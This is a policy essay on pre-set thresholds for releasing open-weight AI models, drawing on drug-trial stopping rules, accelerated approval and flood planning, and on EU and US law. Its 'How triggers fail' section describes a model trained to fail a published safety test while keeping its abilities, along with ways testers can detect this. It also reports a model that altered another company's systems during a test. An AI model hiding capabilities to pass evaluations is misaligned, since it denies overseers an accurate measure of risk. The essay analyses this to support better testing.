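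The move towards earlier review may be the most useful lesson. Before a large training run, a developer could decide what test results would stop it from publishing the weights. It would then have to predict what the model will be able to do. The trouble with "reasonably anticipated" suggests that developers should use such predictions to choose which models to test closely, and base the final decision on the test results.

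### When can a drug trial stop early?

Medical researchers have developed the most detailed methods for setting a decision rule before seeing the data. They often check a trial's results before it ends, because if a drug clearly saves lives, it is wrong to keep giving half the patients a placebo. But each check adds another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If researchers check five times and stop whenever the result passes the usual 5% test, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of appearing to work.

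The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at the early checks. Under the Haybittle–Peto rule, researchers stop early only if the p-value is below 0.001. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing.) At the end they use the ordinary limit of 0.05. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts far stricter and loosens at every check. With five equally spaced checks, the difference between the groups at check *k*, divided by its standard error, must exceed

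2.04 × √(5/*k*)

This gives 4.56 at the first check and 2.04 at the last. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists the matching p-values for both rules. The table applies them to an invented trial of 1,000 patients, in which 30% die without the drug and 20% with it.

| Patients so far | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | p-value | O'Brien–Fleming limit | Haybittle–Peto limit |
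|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 400 | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.021 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 600 | 90 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 0.0047 | 0.0085 | 0.001 |
| 800 | 120 of 400 | 80 of 400 | 0.0011 | 0.0228 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 150 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.0003 | 0.0417 | 0.05 |

After 400 patients, the result would pass an ordinary 5% significance test, but both rules require the trial to continue. Under O'Brien–Fleming, it stops after 600 patients. Under Haybittle–Peto, the stricter rule, the result just misses the limit after 800 patients, so the trial runs to the end. This means that 200 of the last 400 patients go without the drug, and about 20 of them die who would have survived with it. Supporters of open weights make a similar argument about the harm of delaying a release.

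Haybittle–Peto keeps the overall error rate close to 5%, but not exactly at it. Course notes from the University of Washington (2023) correct for this by subtracting 0.001 from the final limit for each earlier check. With four earlier checks, the final limit becomes 0.046.

Developers need a similar rule if they test a model, adjust it and test again. Suppose a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing any one round of tests by luck. If the developer may publish after any pass, the model has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of being cleared for release within five independent rounds. Whoever writes the trigger should therefore fix the number of rounds beforehand. If they allow five, the chance of passing by luck would have to be about 1% in each round to keep the total near 5%.

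Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring committee, made up of doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the drug. The committee sees the results for each group of patients during the trial, but the company and the treating doctors usually do not. It treats the stopping rule as strong guidance and can recommend stopping for a reason the rule does not cover.

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent deaths. Many cardiologists were so confident in the drugs that they considered a placebo group unethical. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs in 1989. It helped that the monitoring wasn't left to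 the cardiologists who were already convinced the drugs worked.

A board for staged AI releases could work the same way. It would hold the pass marks and see the results of each round before the release team did. If the company overruled the board, it would have to explain why in public.

### Approving a drug before the final evidence

The heart drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which was the effect doctors measured. That effect was a surrogate, a result that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. A model's score on a virology test is also a surrogate for the harm people could do with the model.

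Under its accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails. Patients with few other options get drugs years earlier, but some of those drugs turn out not to work.

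The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 because fewer women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. In a larger trial reported in 2019, the drug made almost no difference, with 11.0% of women who took it giving birth before 35 weeks compared with 11.5% on a placebo. The manufacturer contested withdrawal, and the FDA did not withdraw the drug until April 2023, 12 years after approving it. A law of December 2022 made withdrawal faster and let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug.

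Offering an AI model only as a hosted service before releasing its weights resembles accelerated approval, because the developer can still withdraw the model. Publishing the weights on test scores alone would be like granting accelerated approval with no power to withdraw it. Drawing on the 2022 law, a regulator could require the studies that will inform the decision on the weights to start before the hosted stage begins, since a company with a popular product has little reason to hurry them.

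Drug trials are a weaker guide to rare catastrophes. The heart trial settled its question because it counted enough deaths among patients who had agreed to take part. Researchers cannot run a similar trial that exposes some cities to bioterrorists with a new model and compares them with cities that are not exposed.

### Deciding on a flood barrier before the water rises

The town in the first example could close its flood gates within hours, but London cannot build a new tidal barrier that quickly. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) sets out London's plan to protect 1.25 million people and £200 billion of property. The plan is based on a sea-level rise of 90 cm by 2100, but planners can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres.

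The planners drew up four sequences of works, called pathways, rather than building for a single predicted sea level. London could follow each pathway faster or slower depending on how the sea level changed. The planners also fixed in advance the points at which someone would have to make a decision (*Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*). Because major works are expensive and hard to reverse, it is better to keep the choice open for as long as that is safe.

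The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators of change, which cover the sea, the condition of the defences, and the number of people and homes at risk. It reviews the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains.

The decision date depends on when the defences are needed and how long the work takes. On current projections, London needs its end-of-century defences in operation by 2070. GIZ (2024), the German development agency, estimates that a major change to the defences has a lead time of 20 to 30 years. The original plan set the decision for 2050, which would have been just early enough if the work took 20 years but ten years too late if it took 30. The Environment Agency has now moved the decision to 2040 to leave time for planning and approval before construction, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100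 from 2012 to 2023*. Every option stays open until then, including improving the present barrier and building a new one further downstream.

Planners can set a trigger in centimetres by the same reasoning:

trigger level = danger level − rate of rise × (construction time + time between checks)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defences become inadequate once the sea has risen 90 cm, the sea rises 1 cm a year, construction takes 30 years and officials check every five. The trigger should be 55 cm, which leaves 30 years for construction and another five in case the sea passes the trigger just after a check. If the sea starts to rise 2 cm a year, the trigger should drop to 20 cm. Officials who kept it at 55 cm would have less than 18 years to finish a 30-year project, so they have to track the rate of rise as well as the level.

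The same calculation works for AI, except that capabilities tend to double over a fixed period, whereas the sea rises by a steady amount. In the earlier hacking example, the danger point is a 20-hour task, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, and a response takes 22 weeks. If officials test the leading models every six months, they should act when a model can complete a five-hour task. If they test every month, they can wait until nearly ten hours. Frequent testing lets a government wait longer without taking more risk, so even people who mainly want to avoid premature restrictions have good reason to support it.

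Estimates of lead time can also be too optimistic. The Environment Agency now reports that upgrades will take significantly longer than it once thought, and that some flood defences need raising earlier (*Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project*). The agency had decades to adjust. With open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, a government that learned software repairs would take longer than expected would have no time to adjust.

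Flood planning is otherwise the case least similar to releasing open-weight models. Delaying a decision in London does not make the sea rise faster, but when one AI developer holds back a model, a rival may publish first. A mistake in flood planning is also less serious. If London builds a barrier ten years early, it spends the money too soon but can still use the barrier.

### When nobody can withdraw the product

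Regulators in these fields relied on many of the same features, though none of the cases had all of them in good order.

| Case | Did someone fix the rule before the data? | Who judged? | How could the rule loosen? | What could officials undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, using guessed hazards | NIH and its committee | No set procedure until the 1978 revision, then regular amendments | They could halt experiments and have cultures destroyed |
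| Bird flu papers | No | A board advising the government, which had funded the work | The board could vote again | Nothing after publication |
| Medicines | Yes | Independent committees and the FDA | A trial can end early if the drug works | They could stop the trial or withdraw the drug |
| Thames defences | Yes | Environment Agency | Decision dates can move later | They could change most plans until construction begins |

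A way to loosen rules matters to both sides of the dispute over open weights. Developers will accept a strict first threshold more readily if they know when and how it can change. Officials can start strict if they know they won't be stuck with a rule that has become pointless, as NIH was in 1977. To revise a trigger for model weights, regulators could use NIH's later procedure almost unchanged, with open proposals, 30 days for comment and a vote every three months. The procedure would also have to cover tightening, which would affect only models that developers had not yet published.

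The power to withdraw a product is harder to apply to open weights, and it affects how much evidence a regulator should want before approval. Suppose a harmful product would cause 10 deaths a year for ten years, and regulators would notice after two. It would kill 20 people if they could then withdraw it, and 100 if they could not. A regulator willing to accept one expected death could approve the product with a 5% chance that it is harmful if it can be withdrawn, but only a 1% chance if it can't. For steady harms like this, the threshold for publishing weights should be about five times as strict as for hosting the same model.

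Hosting a model has less of a safety advantage over publishing its weights when the potential harm is a sudden disaster. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, shutting down the hosted version afterwards does not stop the virus. The scientists at Asilomar had the same worry about an escaped organism, so they focused on containment. Hosting is still safer than publishing because filters might prevent the attack. But a developer that worries mainly about a single catastrophe should not rely much on being able to switch the model off, and should set a strict threshold for hosting as well.

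## What do governments require, and what can they do if someone else publishes first?

As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the US has a numerical threshold above which developers may not publish a model's weights. The main AI laws use training compute to identify the most advanced models and require their developers to assess risks, publish documents and report accidents.

| Rule | Trigger | Does crossing it forbid release? | What follows | Are open weights covered? |
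|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | No, but the Commission can restrict a model | Risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Published safety framework and reports | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California's | No | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Yes |
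| US voluntary framework | None published | No | Government testing before release | Apparently not |

### Europe's duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed this threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

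Developers who publish a model's weights and basic information about it under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and business customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so it doesn't help the developers of the most capable open-weight models. Some new Chinese licences would probably not qualify either, because they require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

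A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025). For each major risk, signatories define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that users might remove, and they may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. One possible safeguard listed in the Code is to keep the weights private at first.

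These duties come close to a decision trigger, but each developer sets its own tiers and judges its own model. The developer must report its reasons to the AI Office before release, though the Code has no waiting period for officials to approve the model.

The Code also reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For the risk in question, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests, and its developer must not foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code. This is stricter than DeepSeek's lowest tier, where any rival's downloadable model can serve as the reference. A hosted model would be a poor reference for one with published weights, since users can do much more with a model when they have its weights.

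The Code's rules on protecting models from theft are looser, because they don't apply to a model that is less capable than one people can already download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it doesn't show that the downloadable model is safe.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and require its developer to reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so the Commission has to act before publication. The notification rule gives it some chance to do so, because developers can usually predict during training that they will pass 10^25 operations.

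### America's mixture of rules

The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open weights. It lets developers decide whether to publish and directs agencies to create a supportive environment, for instance by helping start-ups and academics get computing power. It also calls for the government to evaluate leading models for national security risks. The plan is a policy statement and does not bind developers.

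The voluntary testing framework set up under the June 2026 presidential order apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this because the government has refused, in a public-records lawsuit, to release a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The policy may also change, since a task force led by Jay Clayton was still shaping the government's relationship with developers in late October, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

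MacCarthy objects to the exclusion of open-weight models, citing two versions of a Meta model. A contractor's mistake gave Muse Spark 1.1, which is closed, access to the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the framework covers only closed models, 1.2 would get less government scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta can switch off 1.1 and couldn't recall 1.2 after publishing its weights.

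California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers open-weight releases, but a young company that publishes weights could easily have less than $500 million in revenue and so have no duty to set thresholds.

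New York came closer to banning some releases. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators removed that provision when they agreed to bring the law into line with California's. The final version requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Supporters of openness can reasonably welcome the change, because without a test or a number for "unreasonable risk", developers would not have known which models they could release. But the revised law gives the state no clear way to stop a dangerous release.

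### Why lawmakers choose compute

A company can estimate training compute before it starts, from the number of processors and the hours they will run. Officials don't have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous, and a model can't lower the figure by deliberately underperforming on a test. These advantages matter for a law because companies need to know in advance whether it applies to them.

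NTIA accepts compute as a first step for finding models that deserve more scrutiny. In 2024 it illustrated how a numerical threshold can go out of date with Llama 3 8B, which outscored the much larger Llama 2 70B. That example is more relevant to thresholds based on size than to those based on compute. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion, so by the usual estimate they needed about 7.2 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 operations, and a compute threshold would have treated them almost alike.

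A later pair of models is better evidence against compute thresholds. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, with about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a third of that threshold. R1 was much better than Llama at mathematics and programming, with less than a tenth of the compute. In 2026, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score at exploiting browser flaws while using the same base model. Better training after the main run can make a model more dangerous without adding much to its total compute.

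Compute thresholds also miss specialised models. NTIA points out that some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters. The Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, but only if they are general-purpose.

The opposite error is to include too many models. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter for the EU AI Office assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, let developers contest it quickly or consider thresholds based on capability. A low threshold does limited damage if crossing it leads only to a short test, but it would do much more if crossing it led to a ban.

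### When the weights are already out

Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. If an American law in July 2026 had barred developers from publishing any model that could complete the attack even once, it would have held back an equally capable American model. But it would not have bound Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, and anyone could soon have downloaded Kimi K3 anyway. European law does apply to foreign developers that put models on the EU market, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with little money in Europe, and it would not remove any copies of the model.

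The remaining responses work against different risks.

| Response | Criminal hacking | Biological weapons | Risks to organisations that use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on domestic use | Little effect | Little effect | Strong effect |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Slows casual misuse | Slows casual misuse | Some effect |
| Controls on physical materials | None | Potentially strong | None |
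| Early access for defenders | Potentially strong | Slow to help | Some effect |
| Agreed international testing | Helps with later models | Helps with later models | Helps with later models |

Governments can limit domestic use, as the US has already done. In late July, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek products, although the order became public only on October 19, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the order covers 102 agencies and includes other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Private use remains legal, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the third-party products as hard to track.

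Such an order can protect an agency from leaks or hidden flaws in a model, but it doesn't stop attackers, who have no reason to obey it. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban on using that model would not have protected the Korean banks. The reports are stronger evidence of misuse than of marginal risk, because they don't establish that the attack would have failed with another model.

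**Duties on hosting platforms.** MacCarthy thinks governments can enforce a ban on a dangerous open-weight model better than critics assume. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run large models on rented computers, and American law can regulate both kinds of company. He compares such a ban to gun control, which can reduce harm even though some criminals still get guns. NTIA also suggested requiring platforms to remove restricted weights.

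The comparison holds for widespread, low-skill misuse, but less well for catastrophes. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 800 are casual users who each have a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, and 200 are determined users who each have a 1% chance. If removing the model from the main sites stops all the casual users, it prevents 80% of the misuse but lowers the expected number of disasters only from 2.08 to 2. For fraud or abusive images, where each user might do similar harm, removal would be well worthwhile.

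Cloud companies can do more to restrict the use of very large models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so even at four bits per parameter its weights take up about a terabyte and need at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A provider could check whether customers' files match a banned model, but fine-tuning changes the files so they no longer match. Checking who rents that many processors would be harder to evade, though it would also burden legitimate customers.

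**Controls on physical materials** work no matter who published the model. The 2025 Action Plan would require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. This would not cover private buyers, who are a more likely route for an attacker. Extending the rule to every sale would be a sensible response to a foreign model with dangerous biological capabilities.

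**Early access for defenders.** Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts closed models' lead over open ones at about six months, which defenders can use to prepare. After a foreign release, defenders can also run the same model as the attackers. In *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, Rosenquist argues against a sweeping ban by pointing out that it would have taken away the Chinese model Hugging Face relied on during the July break-in. But access only helps organisations with staff to fix the flaws a model finds, so a government might do more good by paying for repairs at small hospitals and water companies than by giving them another model.

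**Agreed international testing** is the only one of the five responses that could stop the next foreign release before it happens. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and concludes from its inaction that officials did not consider the risk from Kimi K3 unacceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already monitors the internet closely, but a cyber threat to China's own interests might. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable.

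If Chinese officials come to share the worry about hacking, the two governments could agree on a modest rule. Developers would offer a model as a hosted service for 30 days before publishing its weights, and each country's testers would run the same tests. The testers would need to exchange only the result, not how a model carries out an attack. The existing channel between the countries might be enough to start with. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called for good use of the "China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism" even while protesting against the DeepSeek order.

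MacCarthy wants the US to make access to its market conditional on passing safety tests, for open and closed models alike. This would give the US some leverage over companies that earn money from hosting and licences, but less over one that simply gives its weights away. Hedlin thinks the US would negotiate more credibly if it had leading open-weight models. Otherwise, China could see a proposed safety rule as an American pretext for holding back Chinese industry. Hedlin suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety, payable only on delivery.

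Limits on computing might also slow the next release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026), restrictions on some advanced computing outside China could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Such a delay would give defenders more time, but it would slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

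### The House chairs and the objections to a ban

On November 20, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They made 12 recommendations, including:

- launch an initiative to build American open-weight models
- set a standard for recording where a model came from, and require an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
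- ban Chinese models from the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure and, with limited exceptions, from government systems and contractors' work for the government
- evaluate Chinese models systematically

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) and Bot Mutiny summarise the list. The chairs also asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to have agencies buy their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

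There is a strong case for better records of where companies run these models, because they would need that information if testers found a serious flaw in one. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised it. DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months.

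The proposed procurement bans depend on a model's country of origin, not its measured capabilities. They would keep a weak Chinese translation model out of a federal contract but allow an American model that was better at hacking. That may be reasonable if the concern is the Chinese government's influence over suppliers, but it is a poor way to limit what attackers can do. The proposed evaluations could provide the missing measure of capability if someone set thresholds and specified the response when a model crosses them.

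Opponents fear that a wider ban would damage the US more than China. Brookings argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and cites American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices. The Atlantic Council points to start-ups and scientists who rely on open models, and would rather "regulate conduct, not code". This is a good principle for crimes that police can investigate afterwards, but it offers less protection against an irreversible catastrophe.

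*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the administration has considered a milder measure, which would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the plan would go ahead. Disclosure would help customers who care where a model comes from, but they would not learn from it how dangerous the model is.

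### How triggers fail

The chairs compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which a House committee warned in 2012 was a threat to American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs write that the response came "far too late". The 2012 warning had no threshold or deadline, and nobody had to act on it.

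Governments don't always carry out their formal decisions. By June 2026, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a US trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). There may have been good diplomatic reasons for this, so a trigger should let a named official decline to act, provided that the official explains the decision by a fixed date. In Europe, the problem starts earlier, with monitoring. The Code's chairs complained that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to watch developments at the frontier.

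Developers can also train a model to pass a safety test without making it safe. Suppose a model can complete 40% of realistic hacking tasks, but its developer has trained it to fail the 50 tasks in a published test. The model might score 5% and pass, but anyone who downloads it would still have a model that can complete 40% of realistic tasks. This can happen unintentionally, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until the score looks safe may fix only the behaviour that the test measures. Developers can similarly get around a compute threshold by stopping training just below it and then improving the model with methods that use little compute.

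Testers can keep some tasks secret and replace them often. A much higher score on the secret tasks than on the published ones would suggest that the developer had trained the model to fail the published tasks. The EU's Code helps a little by requiring at least five randomly chosen samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples might expose a model that fails in a strangely uniform way. Worst-case fine-tuning is a stronger check because it is meant to recover abilities that training has only hidden.

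### Has the evidence changed, or only the deadline?

The third failure is to raise the threshold when a model reaches it. Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model that succeeds in at least 50% of simulated attacks. Its new model scores 55%, and the developer announces that the threshold should be 60%. If it can always do this, it will never have to withhold a model.

The company may still be right. US officials had good reason to raise the export limit once ordinary desktops had reached it, and NIH had good reason to relax its rules once infection specialists had shown that the laboratory bacteria were harmless. If nobody could revise a threshold, people would have to follow it even after learning it was wrong.

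One way to tell a legitimate change to a threshold from an excuse is to look at the kind of evidence behind it. A new study might find that models scoring 55% on the simulated network almost never succeed against a network with active defenders. That would justify a higher threshold, because the score would indicate less risk of harm than previously thought. A competitor's launch date or the money already spent on the model would not justify one, because neither changes what the score indicates about harm.

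If a foreign developer publishes a model that scores 60%, a government would do better to leave its threshold at 50%, record that both the foreign and domestic models have crossed it, and change its response. It might then let the domestic developer publish while starting the repairs and checks on suppliers that the greater danger calls for. Raising the threshold to 60% would hide the reason for those measures.

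A developer is much more believable if it announces a study's design, and which results would change the threshold, before seeing its own model's score than if it looks for a study afterwards. It should have to accept a stricter threshold if the study supports one. The new threshold should normally apply only to later models. If waiting would have serious downsides, people with no stake in the release could decide whether to apply it sooner.

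Current rules require developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks, but not to set thresholds before seeing a model's results. Signatories of the EU's Code must record how and why they changed their framework, with a version number and date. Large developers in California must publish a material change and their reasons within 30 days. In both places, a developer could see a bad result, raise its threshold and then explain why. Publishing the model's result against both the old and new thresholds would take almost no extra work, and requiring it would let outsiders see whether the model was released only because the threshold changed.
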